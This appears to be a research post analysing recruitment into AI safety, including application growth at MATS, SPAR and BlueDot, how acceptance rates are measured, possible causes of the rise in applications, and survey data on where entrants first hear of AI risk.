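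BlueDot has grown a lot since. According to 80,000 Hours, its courses have reached over 7,000 people, and almost 1,000 of them now work on AI safety full-time. That is surprisingly close to McAleese's 2025 estimate of about 1,100 FTE for the whole field. BlueDot probably counts many jobs that McAleese did not, since otherwise nearly everyone in AI safety would have taken its courses. 80,000 Hours does not credit BlueDot with all of these careers, but argues that making each person only about 10% more likely to enter the field would be worth nearly 100 careers. In the 2022 cohort, the 20 made up 16% of those working in the field two years later, so 10% is plausible, but nobody has measured it for the later courses.

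### MATS on YouTube and TikTok

In 2023 MATS tried recruiting through the new media directly. Until then it had relied mainly on word of mouth, AI safety groups on Slack, LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, and the job boards of 80,000 Hours and AI Safety Fundamentals. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, presented this narrow outreach as a strength. Critics had accused training programmes of growing the field too fast and of training people who would end up making AI more capable instead of safer. Kidd replied that MATS was designed to attract people who cared about catastrophic risk, and that its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. He illustrated this with answers from 381 people who had registered interest in the summer 2023 programme and were asked how they had heard of it. Those answers are likely to reflect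 where MATS advertised.

MATS also advertised that summer programme through a Twitter post and a mention by Rob Miles on his YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result. In May 2023, while applications were still open, MATS reported that it had not yet seen a "massive influx" from these sources. It was also putting more effort into advertising to AI safety student groups, because there were now more of them.

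No massive influx came later either. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports 461 applicants to the programme, and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports 429 to the next one. These totals don't show how many applicants came from Miles's channels, so he could have sent five or a hundred, but not thousands. Applications also did not rise over the following months. AI risk became mainstream news that same spring, so the news did not bring MATS a flood of applicants at that point either.

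The trial was not a fair test of what video can do for the field, because MATS was a bad fit for most new viewers. It wanted applicants who knew as much as someone who had finished the AI Safety Fundamentals course, ideally with research experience at postgraduate level. Its median scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. A viewer who had first heard of AI risk from Miles that month would have needed to take a course before applying, and might have applied a year or two later and forgotten to mention him. A single plug is also little publicity. The trial does suggest that few people go straight from a video to an advanced research fellowship, which both sides could accept.

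BlueDot Impact's *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that most people came to the course through referrals and that paid advertisements performed quite poorly, even though a beginners' course should have a better chance with the general public. 80,000 Hours also had disappointing results from its own advertising. But a referral, like an answer to MATS's question about how people had heard of it, identifies only the last step before an application. The student, the friend who recommended the course, or both may have spent the previous month watching videos about AI.

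### What programmes add

If media can create interest but seldom produce entrants by themselves, programmes must supply something that a video does not. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13). A determined person can learn many of the skills alone, as the software engineer with the five-month grant set out to do, but getting a reference from a researcher they have never met is much harder. When MATS (2026) analysed its own selection process, it found that references from AI safety organisations were the most useful kind. Successful and enthusiastic alumni are more likely to answer such surveys, so these numbers are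 a better guide to how a fellowship helps than to how often it helps.

More recent evidence comes from Kairos (2026), a field-building organisation that supports university groups and runs SPAR, a remote programme that pairs entrants with research mentors. After taking over a series of short residential workshops, Kairos concluded that they were the best way it knew to move people already introduced to AI safety into full-time work. This is very close to Bergal's guess about in-person events. Kairos also identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked the results by hand.

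Kairos began in mid-2024, so these 80 people came later than anyone in the 2023 survey, and they show that programmes were still leading to jobs well after ChatGPT. As with BlueDot's 85, it is uncertain whether they would have found jobs anyway. Kairos thinks it was the main influence on a very large fraction of them, partly because many had been through no other AI safety programme. It said this while announcing $50 million from Coefficient Giving and advertising for staff, so it had good reason to present its record well. The grant came from Bergal's team, which also funds BlueDot, MATS and 80,000 Hours, so almost all the evidence for this view comes from one funder and the organisations it supports.

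Kairos also says that the most promising people in its programmes now start doing useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. If that is right, people who became interested because of the news in 2023, or even the videos of 2025, have had enough time to enter the field. A survey of recent hires could now include them, but the 2023 survey was too early to do so.

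SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos reports that many applicants said recent events had triggered their interest, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. These people seem to have applied because of the news, as the first view would predict, but they still needed a programme. SPAR expected to accept well over 500 applicants, and Kairos planned six workshops between June and November for about 30 people each.

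## How large the rise in applications was, and what caused it

SPAR's jump from 2,400 applications to 6,000 covers only two rounds, so it can't show when the rise began. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers a longer period, counting completed applications for five cohorts, from 6.0 in summer 2024 to 10.0 in summer 2026. People applied for 6.0 more than a year after ChatGPT's release, but Rocket and colleagues reported totals for the two previous programmes, which extend the series back to summer 2023, when AI risk had just become mainstream news.

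| MATS programme | Applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | +157% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 878 | +105% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | +52% |

Each winter programme attracted fewer applicants than the summer one before it, so the fairest comparison is between the same season in different years. Applications grew by 23% between summer 2024 and summer 2025 and by 52% over the following year, an average of about 37% a year. Starting from summer 2023 instead raises the average to 69% a year, because applications more than doubled between that summer and the next.

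The choice of starting date explains most of the difference between the growth rates MATS has given. In September 2025, Kidd (2025) wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that applications had been increasing by 70% a year. He didn't give a starting date, but the summer figures only give a rate that high if they start in 2023. Applications grew by 78% a year from summer 2023 to summer 2025, but by only 23% from summer 2024 to summer 2025. In January 2026, he said on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that applications were growing by 1.4 to 1.7 times a year, "depending upon how you slice it".

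### What MATS counted

What counted as a completed application changed over the years, so none of these rates is a like-for-like comparison. For summer 2025, MATS asked candidates to fill in a general application and then apply to particular mentors, and warned that the mentors' questions could be "quite hard". For winter 2026, it similarly considered only people who had also applied to at least one stream, meaning a mentor or small group of mentors with a shared research agenda.

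Those extra applications took a lot of work. One applicant, who blogs as yeedrag, recorded spending four hours on the general MATS application and another 13 on the streams, before a coding test and a work test (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025).

For summer 2026, MATS shortened the general application so that most people could finish it in one to two hours. Applicants chose their mentors only after two rounds of screening. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts with 2,203 applicants, the 2,210 in the table minus seven duplicates. They include 212 who failed the first screen and 1,187 who passed it but never reached the stage of choosing mentors. So an application in 10.0 was complete once someone had submitted the short form.

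The number of applicants depends on which stage is counted. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who applied at the first stage and about 7% of those who completed every stage. It supported 98 fellows in that cohort. If those 98 were everyone it accepted, about 2,280 people began an application and roughly 1,400 finished, which is close to the 1,454 in the table.

So about 2,280 people applied at the first stage for summer 2025 and 2,210 did so for summer 2026. On that comparison, applications did not grow in the most recent year, although the table shows 52% growth. The 2,280 is an estimate, which would be too low if some people turned down their offers and too high if MATS's first-stage total included unfinished forms. The true growth was probably well below 52%, and it may have been zero.

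Some of the 1,184 applicants in 2024 may have wanted a winter place, because MATS's *Program Overview* for that year invited people to apply for summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 at the same time. Applicants also had to pass a first stage before they saw any mentor's questions. If MATS counted everyone who finished that stage, the 1,184 is more comparable to the 2,210 of 2026 than to the 1,454 of 2025. The average growth rate of 37% a year over the two years would then be more reliable than the rate for either year.

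The most reliable measure of the rise in applications to MATS is the change from 2023 to 2025, because in both years applicants generally faced demanding questions and tasks from individual mentors. Summer applications roughly tripled, from 461 to 1,454, as did winter applications, from 429 to 1,296. Even considerable inconsistency in the counting would not account for a rise this large.

### Acceptance rates since 2022

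MATS's acceptance rate has fallen since before ChatGPT, though nobody has published a count of its applicants from that time. It accepted 33% in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 15% in both summer 2023 and the following winter. By summer 2025 the rate was about 7% of those who finished applying, and for summer 2026 MATS offered places to 126 people, or 5.7%.

Whether MATS became more selective in 2026 again depends on how the acceptance rate is defined. It became more selective compared with the 7% rate for 2025, but slightly easier to get into compared with the 4.3% rate for first-stage applicants, which is the closer match. On the podcast, Kidd gave both kinds of rate and suggested that people focus on the one around 7%. He was encouraging listeners to apply at the time, but that rate is also more useful to somebody who means to finish the application.

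An acceptance rate also depends on how many places there are. MATS had 60 fellows in the main phase of its summer 2023 programme and made about twice as many offers for summer 2026. If applications had only doubled too, the acceptance rate would have stayed about the same, but it fell by more than half.

Acceptance rates at other programmes are often very low. Kidd thought that Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 2% of applicants. yeedrag believed that ERA, another research fellowship, made offers to about 1%. Neither estimate comes with a figure for an earlier year, so they don't show whether applications have grown.

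### BlueDot, SPAR and the other programmes

The fastest growth rate anyone has given is for BlueDot Impact. In September 2025, Kidd passed on a figure from Josh Landes that applications to BlueDot were increasing 4.7-fold each year. On the podcast four months later, Kidd said they were growing by about 370% a year, which is the same rate expressed as a percentage increase. He didn't say how many applications there were, what dates the figure covered or which courses it included.

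The 4.7-fold annual growth rate probably describes only a short recent period. BlueDot's 2022 alignment course received 450 applications, and growth at that rate would have brought the number to about 47,000 by 2025. Yet BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* says it had trained about 5,000 people up to 2025, including those on its biosecurity courses. Selective admissions probably don't explain the gap, since BlueDot accepted three-quarters of applicants in 2022 and an online course has less reason than a residential fellowship to turn most of them away.

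BlueDot was growing quickly, though. By mid-2026, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* gave the total number of people trained as more than 10,000, so BlueDot had trained about as many people in a year or so as in all the years before. That number depends on how many groups BlueDot decides to run as well as on how many people apply.

SPAR's rise seems to have been nearly as steep. For autumn 2025 it offered more than 80 projects, nearly twice as many as in its previous round, and expected to accept over 200 people. A participant, yeedrag, put the acceptance rate at around 18%, which would mean between 1,100 and 1,700 applicants if SPAR accepted 200 to 300 people. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) then announced more than 130 projects in *SPAR Spring 2026*. If the 2,400 applications that Kairos reported were for that spring round, and the 6,000 for the one after it, applications to SPAR rose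 about fourfold in a year.

Some of this may come from counting applications instead of people. SPAR applicants can apply to several projects, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular one in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications. If Kairos counted each project application separately, the 6,000 applications could have come from far fewer people. SPAR is also easier to try for than MATS, because it is remote and part-time, it doesn't ask for references, and some projects don't require research experience. People who respond to a burst of news probably include many who could apply to SPAR but would not yet have a chance of getting into MATS.

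Dated counts are hard to find for 80,000 Hours' advising calls, GovAI's policy fellowships, university groups and most employers. The best general description is a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*. Its author had received several rejections and collected letters from more than 20 organisations. According to the post, each fellowship now turns away hundreds of people and sometimes thousands.

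Adding the programmes' totals together would overcount newcomers, because one person can apply to several programmes. One newcomer, yeedrag, applied to seven: SPAR, MATS, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, MARS, Astra, ERA and LASR. The applications took about 63 hours in all and would have taken longer if yeedrag had started from scratch each time. Most fellowships asked similar questions, so yeedrag recommended polishing the MATS answers and reusing them. Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, accepted the same references and coding score as MATS. yeedrag received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra, and went to Astra.

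### Applicants and jobs

When Kidd posted the 70% figure, he asked whether it was the growth rate of AI safety. McAleese's staffing estimates suggest that the field is growing much more slowly. They rise from 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. Technical staff alone grew from about 300 to 600, or 26% a year. McAleese's own figure for technical staff is 21% a year, based on an exponential curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025.

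McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had working on AI safety. The technical list has 70 entries and 645 FTE, of which 620 were at organisations still active in 2025. The other list, which covers policy, advocacy and similar work, has 45 entries and 489 FTE. The lists are rough. For example, Apart Research appears twice among the technical organisations, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

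The 21% may also understate the growth. McAleese listed one founding year and one staff figure for each organisation. If the curve uses that staff figure for every year since the founding, it rises only when a new organisation starts, not when an existing one hires. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff and a founding date of 2021. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR AI, a research non-profit, was doubling.

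Readers criticised the estimate for leaving people out. A university researcher in technical safety objected that McAleese had really counted the staff of AI safety organisations, and that plenty of safety research is done in places that don't use that label. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who splits their time between safety and ordinary work on language models. The estimate also includes some people it shouldn't. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 staff listed there worked on the relevant questions.

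These errors would have to be very large to close the gap. Applications to MATS grew by about 75% a year between 2023 and 2025, while none of the growth rates for staff in the technical field is above 30%. Kidd used a rate of about 25%, which would add around 275 jobs a year to a base of 1,100. SPAR received more than twenty times that many applications in a single round. Departures also create openings, and many SPAR applicants are students who aren't looking for a job yet, but it has clearly become easier to find a programme to apply to than a paid job in AI safety. Kidd blamed employers' very high standards and perhaps a shortage of founders.

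### Why applications rose

Several changes between 2023 and 2026 could each have raised the number of applications. They would produce different patterns, and programmes could test for most of them by adding a few questions to their application forms.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| News, podcasts and video | Rises soon after a big story or a popular video, at beginners' courses first | The date and source of each applicant's first exposure |
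| Progress in AI | Rises after important new models, including those that got little coverage | Weekly application counts for courses that are always open |
| More programmes and better pay | Rises after a new track, a new fellowship or a higher stipend | The number of different people who apply across all programmes |
| Advertising | Rises mainly among people who saw the advertisements | Separate links for each advertisement |
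| A weak technology job market | More applicants who are out of work, and similar rises at programmes unrelated to safety | Applicants' employment, and counts from other machine learning programmes |
| Repeat applicants | Applications growing faster than first-time applicants | The number of first-time applicants in each cohort |
| Shorter forms and help from AI | More of those who begin an application finishing it, and more applications per person | The share who finish, and how much of the text AI wrote |

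The news alone does not explain the timing of applications to MATS. Applications for summer 2023 were open when Hinton left Google, and people could apply for the winter programme after the extinction statement came out, yet winter drew 32 fewer applications than summer. Winter programmes normally attract fewer people, and this drop of 7% was smaller than the 26% and 11% of the next two winters, so there may have been a small underlying rise. Astra was also recruiting for that winter and may have drawn some people away. But the threefold growth of the next two years had not yet begun.

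The big increase came in the applications due by April 2024, about a year after the pause letter. Someone who first worried about AI in spring 2023 might well have needed a year to take a course and learn enough machine learning to apply. Allowing for this delay makes the news explanation more plausible but harder to test, because there is nearly always a big AI story about a year before any rise in applications. It would help to know when the 1,184 applicants first heard of AI risk. If a large share named spring 2023, the case that the news caused the rise would be strong.

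AI progress is difficult to separate from news about it. The SPAR applicants who mentioned Claude Mythos had probably read about the model, but they might have ignored the same articles if its abilities had been less impressive. MATS could provide a comparison, because its deadline for 10.0 was 18 January 2026, too early for Mythos to have had any effect. The next deadlines, for the autumn 2026 and winter 2027 programmes, were 7 June and 6 September. If applications to MATS rose as sharply as those to SPAR, a common cause such as the news or the new models would be likely, but if they stayed level, SPAR's expansion would be a better explanation.

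Better pay explains very little of the rise at MATS, because pay fell. Stipends were $40 an hour in summer 2023, and Rocket and colleagues reported a cut to $30 the following winter. The cut followed a survey of former fellows, who would have taken part for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% of whom would have come for nothing. But they had already benefited from the programme, and MATS had heard of one person whom the lower stipend put off. Fellows received $12,000 for ten weeks in summer 2025 and $15,000 for twelve weeks in summer 2026, which is $30 and about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. By then the raw count of applications had more than quadrupled, while the hourly rate had fallen by about a fifth. The stipend for winter 2027 is $6,400 a month, which is $40 an hour again by the conversion MATS used in 2023.

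Other programmes pay much more. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* offers $8,400 a month, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts Anthropic's total at a little over $65,000 for four months. Kidd said that a junior software engineer joining a leading AI company could expect around $350,000 a year, and that people on safety teams earned as much as anyone else there. Applicants may also be thinking about these later salaries, so pay across the field could attract people to MATS even when the stipend is modest.

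The number of programmes has grown too. The post about rejection letters lists more than a dozen technical research programmes above the introductory level. A new fellowship can bring in people who would not have applied anywhere else, or it can just add another application from someone like yeedrag, who was already applying to others. MATS has also widened its range of subjects. After winter 2023–24 it planned to support mentors in AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should control AI, which would have opened the programme to applicants who had no interest in machine learning research. But in MATS 10.0, 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants chose the empirical track, which consists mostly of experiments on AI models, so about three-quarters of applicants would have remained even if MATS had offered only that track.

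Advertising came too late to explain the growth at MATS before 2026. Apart from the 2023 trial with Rob Miles's channels, MATS had "only just started" to advertise by January 2026, according to Kidd. It had sponsored NeurIPS (a large machine learning conference), the podcast on which he was speaking and several other venues he didn't name. MATS began to advertise at about the same time as it shortened its form, so it's unclear from the 10.0 total which had more effect. MATS should be able to work some of this out, since it gave the podcast's listeners their own link to the application page. Kidd thought advertising was probably the main reason for BlueDot's growth. But BlueDot's paid advertisements performed poorly in March 2024, though it may have become better at advertising since.

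A poor job market for programmers could have made a funded fellowship more attractive. MATS does compete with technology companies for people, since 41% of its summer 2023 fellows said they might have worked at one if they had not joined. If laid-off engineers had caused most of the rise, students should have become a smaller share of applicants, but MATS reports that the share enrolled somewhere stayed within a fairly narrow range. This is only weak evidence against the job market explanation, because MATS gives no percentages and has no figure for 6.0, and because a young graduate who can't find work might stay on for a master's degree and apply as a student.

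Repeat applicants must account for some of the growth, because the pool of people MATS has rejected grows with every cohort. Almost all the rejection letters in the forum post encouraged people to apply again. More than 1,100 people completed applications for winter 2026 but were not accepted. If one in five of them had reapplied for summer 2026, they would have made up about a tenth of the total. MATS found between 3 and 24 duplicate applications within each cohort, too few to matter. It can also identify repeat applicants, since it has compared their results with those of first-time applicants, but it has not said how many there are.

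AI could have made it easier to apply to many programmes at once. MATS forbids applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless the form allows it, and it checks the text with detection software. In its analysis, MATS found that reviewers tended to mark down applications that seemed to contain AI writing, so some people evidently use it anyway. MATS didn't report there whether the share has grown. Applicants can also save time without AI, as yeedrag's copying shows.

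The shorter form is the most convincing explanation for the rise from summer 2025 to summer 2026. About 64% of those who began an application in 2025 finished it, and the 2026 form was much shorter. The tripling between 2023 and 2025 is harder to explain. Stipends did not rise and there was very little advertising, so the remaining explanations are the news, better AI, a wider choice of subjects and people applying again. MATS could narrow this down by publishing how many first-time applicants submitted the first form for each cohort. If that number also tripled, most of the rise must have come from people new to the programme, rather than from repeat applicants or changes to the later stages.

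## Where entrants first hear of AI safety

If news, podcasts and video caused much of the rise in applications, the share of entrants who first heard of AI risk that way should have grown. Nobody seems to have published a large survey of where entrants from both before and after ChatGPT first heard of it. The closest evidence comes from surveys of effective altruists, LessWrong readers and people known to funders, and the results differ widely.

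### Why surveys disagree

The share of people who name 80,000 Hours depends heavily on the question and who answers it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists three relevant questions in its 2024 EA Survey. The table also includes Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences and 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its own users.

| Survey | What people were naming | Share who named 80,000 Hours |
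|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2024 | Where they first heard of effective altruism (one answer) | 15.8% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | What was important in getting them involved (any number of answers) | 59.2% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | What had most helped them have an impact in the past year (any number of answers) | 34.1% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 | The four main influences on their career | 20% |
| 80,000 Hours users, 2022 | The most influential effective altruism resource for their career | 61% |

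The first two figures come from the same survey. Someone who heard of effective altruism from a friend and then spent weeks reading the 80,000 Hours website would count towards the 59.2% but not the 15.8%. Respondents also chose nearly four answers to the second question, on average. Quoting 59.2% as the share of effective altruists who first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours would overstate that share almost fourfold.

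The 61% is high mainly because the sample included only people who had used 80,000 Hours. The figure therefore measures how much its users value it, not how many people in AI safety entered the field through it.

Even a question about first exposure can be hard to answer, because people often come across several sources around the same time and have to remember them years later. In the 2024 EA Survey, some people who said they first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew added that this person had sent them to 80,000 Hours. An organiser of Estonia's effective altruism group asked which answer its course participants should choose. The group advertised the course on Facebook, about a third of participants found it through a friend, and the reading included articles from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong. A participant could reasonably have picked any of these, or the group itself.

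### First exposure before ChatGPT

In 2020, Open Phil (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people who were working on risks to humanity's long-term future or might do so. It asked for their "origin stories" and how they had first learned about effective altruism or related ideas (most often LessWrong's approach to reasoning and Bostrom's arguments about human extinction). One person sorted 217 of the answers by source. The median respondent first came across these ideas in 2015, at age 20, and 27% did so by age 18.

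Someone the respondent knew played a part in 79 of the 217 first exposures, or 36%. Open Phil also used a narrower category for cases in which that person was central to the story, which covered about 26%. It excluded cases such as a friend mentioning *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in passing, after which the respondent read it all and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong. Open Phil attributed those to the book, though the person sorting the answers admitted that this distinction might be a mistake. No single person introduced more than two respondents, so a few recruiters can't explain the figure.

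Only about 2% of Open Phil's respondents (four or five people) named podcasts, compared with about 7% in the EA Survey of the same year. Open Phil attributed the difference to timing. Only 3% of EA Survey respondents who got involved before 2017 had first heard of effective altruism from a podcast, and most of Open Phil's respondents had also got involved by then. Open Phil had asked its advisers for people who had come to their attention since 2017, but those people had typically taken two to four years to get noticed.

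This delay affects any survey of established people. Someone who first heard of AI risk in spring 2023 and took as long to get noticed would have come to a funder's attention between 2025 and 2027. A survey that relies on funders' contacts is likely to miss a new route into the field for several years after the route opens.

A survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people start careers in the field, gives a very different picture of the same period. The survey, run in early 2021, asked people interested in AI safety what information and help they needed and why they weren't working on the problem. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser guessed from the timing of the replies that half the respondents came from Rob Miles's audience. The organiser also said that AI Safety Support had shared the survey as widely as it could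 and that most respondents had never dealt with the organisation before.

At least 120 people answered the question about what would help them, so the guess implies that about 60 of them came from Miles. The guess is rough, and some of these people may have known about AI risk before they saw his videos. But they cared enough to fill in a form about working on it nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. Video was already reaching potential entrants, even though Open Phil's survey the year before had found almost nobody who came through podcasts.

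One of the two surveys found its respondents through a funder's advisers and the other through an open link, and neither measures the share of all entrants who came from video. The organiser also remembered that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed but that they hadn't heard of. That fits Bergal's view that people interested in AI risk often need someone to show them what to do next.

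The same post summarises interviews by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, with close to 100 AI researchers, only 39% of whom had heard of AI alignment. These researchers already had many of the technical skills that AI safety programmes look for, and many of them could have first heard of the field from a news story. Interviewing a similar group today would show how much the publicity since 2023 has changed that share.

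### The EA Survey from 2014 to 2024

The EA Survey is the best available record of how first exposure has changed, because it has asked respondents where they first heard of effective altruism since 2014. LessWrong was the most common answer in 2014, at 39.1%, but its share had fallen to single digits by 2024. The share for 80,000 Hours rose from 3–5% in 2014 and 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, and was 24.6% among the people who had joined most recently.

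The old route through Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong lost much of its relative importance among effective altruists years before ChatGPT. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss already listed LessWrong among the sources that were becoming less common. The share of people who said it had been important in getting them involved fell from 44.1% in 2014 to around 20% in 2017, and has stayed near there since.

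The 2022 and 2024 surveys are the most useful pair for judging the effect of ChatGPT.

| Where people first heard of effective altruism | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone they knew | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| A book, article or blog post | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 4.4% | 8.4% |

The share of people introduced through personal contact fell by almost five percentage points, as the first view would predict, but there is little sign that those points went to the mass media. The biggest increase was for Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex), which has been part of the rationalist community for years. Video other than TED talks was the first source for only 2% of men and 0.4% of women in 2024. Of the 65 people who said an article had introduced them to effective altruism, six named a philosophy paper by Peter Singer, the most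 common answer, and three named articles about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement before the exchange collapsed.

Podcasts brought in a larger share of the people who joined between 2015 and 2022 than of those who joined later, but this decline may reflect the history of one show. In 2020, Sam Harris interviewed the philosopher Will MacAskill on his podcast *Making Sense* and publicly pledged to give part of his income to effective charities. In that year's survey, about 60% of the people who had first heard of effective altruism from a podcast had heard of it from Harris, and in 2024 the figure was still about half. The share may have fallen because most of his interested listeners had already joined. The decline is very weak evidence about how many people first heard of AI risk from one of the many podcasts that have discussed it since 2023.

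For people who came through Harris, the survey records only the podcast, but deliberate recruitment may also have played a part. A staff member at Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, said his organisation had done a lot of work behind the scenes on Harris's involvement.

In 2024, Rethink Priorities tried to measure this kind of recruitment by sorting 1,196 written answers. Active efforts by effective altruists, such as advertisements and talks, accounted for 31.2% of first exposures. Another 24% came from material that effective altruists had made but weren't directly promoting, as when someone searched for career advice and found 80,000 Hours. The remaining 44.8% involved neither. That last group includes both people who heard from a friend and people who read a newspaper article, which makes it hard to compare the old routes with the new ones.

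### Who sent people to the survey

80,000 Hours and Astral Codex Ten advertised the EA Survey to their audiences, which could easily have raised their scores. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came to the survey from 80,000 Hours and 14.6% from Astral Codex Ten. Rethink Priorities checked the size of this effect by removing each group of respondents in turn.

Excluding respondents referred by 80,000 Hours lowered the share who had first heard of effective altruism there from 15.8% to 11.5%, and 80,000 Hours dropped from the second most common source to the third. The share who called it important in getting them involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%, still the highest of any source. Excluding respondents referred by Astral Codex Ten lowered the share who had first heard of effective altruism there from 8.4% to 4.6%.

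That is almost exactly the blog's unadjusted 4.4% in 2022, so its apparent growth could have come largely from sending more of its readers to the survey. It has many readers to send, since 5,975 people took the blog's own survey in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025).

These adjustments probably remove too many people, though. Someone who discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours and still reads its newsletter is quite likely to find the survey there, so the adjustments exclude some people 80,000 Hours did recruit. Its true figure is more likely to be between 11.5% and 15.8%. The 24.6% for the most recent joiners includes people 80,000 Hours sent to the survey, so it may also be too high.

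### Shares and numbers

A source's share of newcomers can fall even if it brings in as many people as before. Suppose 100 people joined a movement in 2014, 40 of them through a particular forum. Ten years later the forum still brings in 40 people a year, but student groups, podcasts and a careers website have grown so much that 800 people now join each year. The forum's share has dropped from 40% to 5%. If it had instead brought in 60 of those 800 people, its share would still have fallen, to 7.5%.

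Similarly, GiveWell, a charity evaluator that once introduced many people to effective altruism, was named by a smaller share of respondents over time, but by similar numbers in different years. One of the survey's researchers reported this after a reader asked whether sources such as GiveWell and LessWrong were really getting worse at recruiting. The number who named Giving What We Can seemed to have fallen along with its share. The researcher gave no count for LessWrong, so the number who named it may have held steady or fallen.

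Raw numbers are also hard to compare between years, because the number of respondents changes. The survey had just over 2,000 in 2020 and more than 3,500 in 2022. If 100 people had named a source in both years, its share would have fallen from about 5% to under 3%. That could happen because other sources were recruiting more people, or because the organisers had advertised the survey to more of those sources' audiences. One reader suspected that people from LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten had become less likely to visit the places where the organisers advertised it.

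Each survey also includes people who joined long ago, so its overall percentages change slowly when a new route opens. Looking only at recent joiners helps, but people may lose interest at different rates depending on how they found the field. If those who came through podcasts lose interest sooner than those who came through friends, for example, podcasts would look less important among people who joined five years ago than they were at the time.

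### Effective altruists and AI safety entrants

The EA Survey covers people in effective altruism, many of whom care mainly about global poverty or animal welfare. Many people in AI safety have nothing to do with effective altruism. If news coverage has brought people directly into AI safety, they are the ones the survey is most likely to miss.

Even effective altruists who work on AI safety can have first heard of effective altruism and of AI safety years apart. David Moss, who helps run the survey, said earlier analyses had found that about 60% of people who prioritised the long-term future had previously put a different cause first. If someone first heard of effective altruism from a book about malaria nets in 2016 but took no interest in AI until a friend explained the risk in 2021, the survey would record the book as their introduction.

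80,000 Hours may have brought those two moments closer together. In early 2025 it decided to concentrate on helping people make advanced AI go well, so people who find it now are more likely to hear about AI risk straight away. Both that change and its YouTube channel, AI in Context, came after the 2024 survey. The team had expected the channel's first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views (Messinger, 2025, *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*), but it got millions. None of the surveys so far could have included anyone who first heard of AI risk from that video.

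The most engaged respondents to the 2024 EA Survey were slightly more likely than the less engaged to have first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew (19.9% against 15.6%). They were much more likely to say that contact with other effective altruists had been important in getting them involved (60.9% against 26.5%). This fits the idea that how people first hear matters less than whom they meet afterwards.

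This result doesn't prove that meeting people made respondents more committed, since committed people go to more events and so meet more effective altruists. One reader of the 2022 results objected similarly that the survey's definition of high engagement mentioned attending conferences. The researchers replied that people can attend something without thinking it important. For instance, far more respondents had read a book about effective altruism than had attended a local group, but more people called groups important. This reasonably answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't settle whether the contact or the commitment came first.

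### LessWrong's readers

LessWrong's reader survey, an unofficial census held most years, is one of the few sources with recent data on how people arrived. Respondents report how they found the forum, not how they first heard of AI risk. Moderators reported a surge of people interested in AI in spring 2023, so any new route should have shown up at least slightly in the next two censuses.

| How readers found LessWrong | 2023 (523 answers) | 2024 (260 answers) |
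|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Astral Codex Ten or Slate Star Codex | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| Another blog | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| A search engine | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| An effective altruism site | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Yudkowsky's fan fiction was the most common source in both censuses, although he finished it in 2015. In 2023, five people (1% of the total) had come from a newspaper or other news source favourable to LessWrong. All five had been in the community for five years or less, so news may have become slightly more important, but five people are far too few to support a trend. Neither census reported a separate figure for podcasts or video.

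The 2024 results also break down how people who had been in the community for a year or less found it. Nine of the 42 came from Scott Alexander's blog, eight from the fan fiction, seven from another blog and only two through a friend. But only 26 respondents said they were that new, so the 42 must include some people who had been there longer or hadn't said. This weakens what otherwise looks like good evidence that the older reading route was still bringing people in after ChatGPT.

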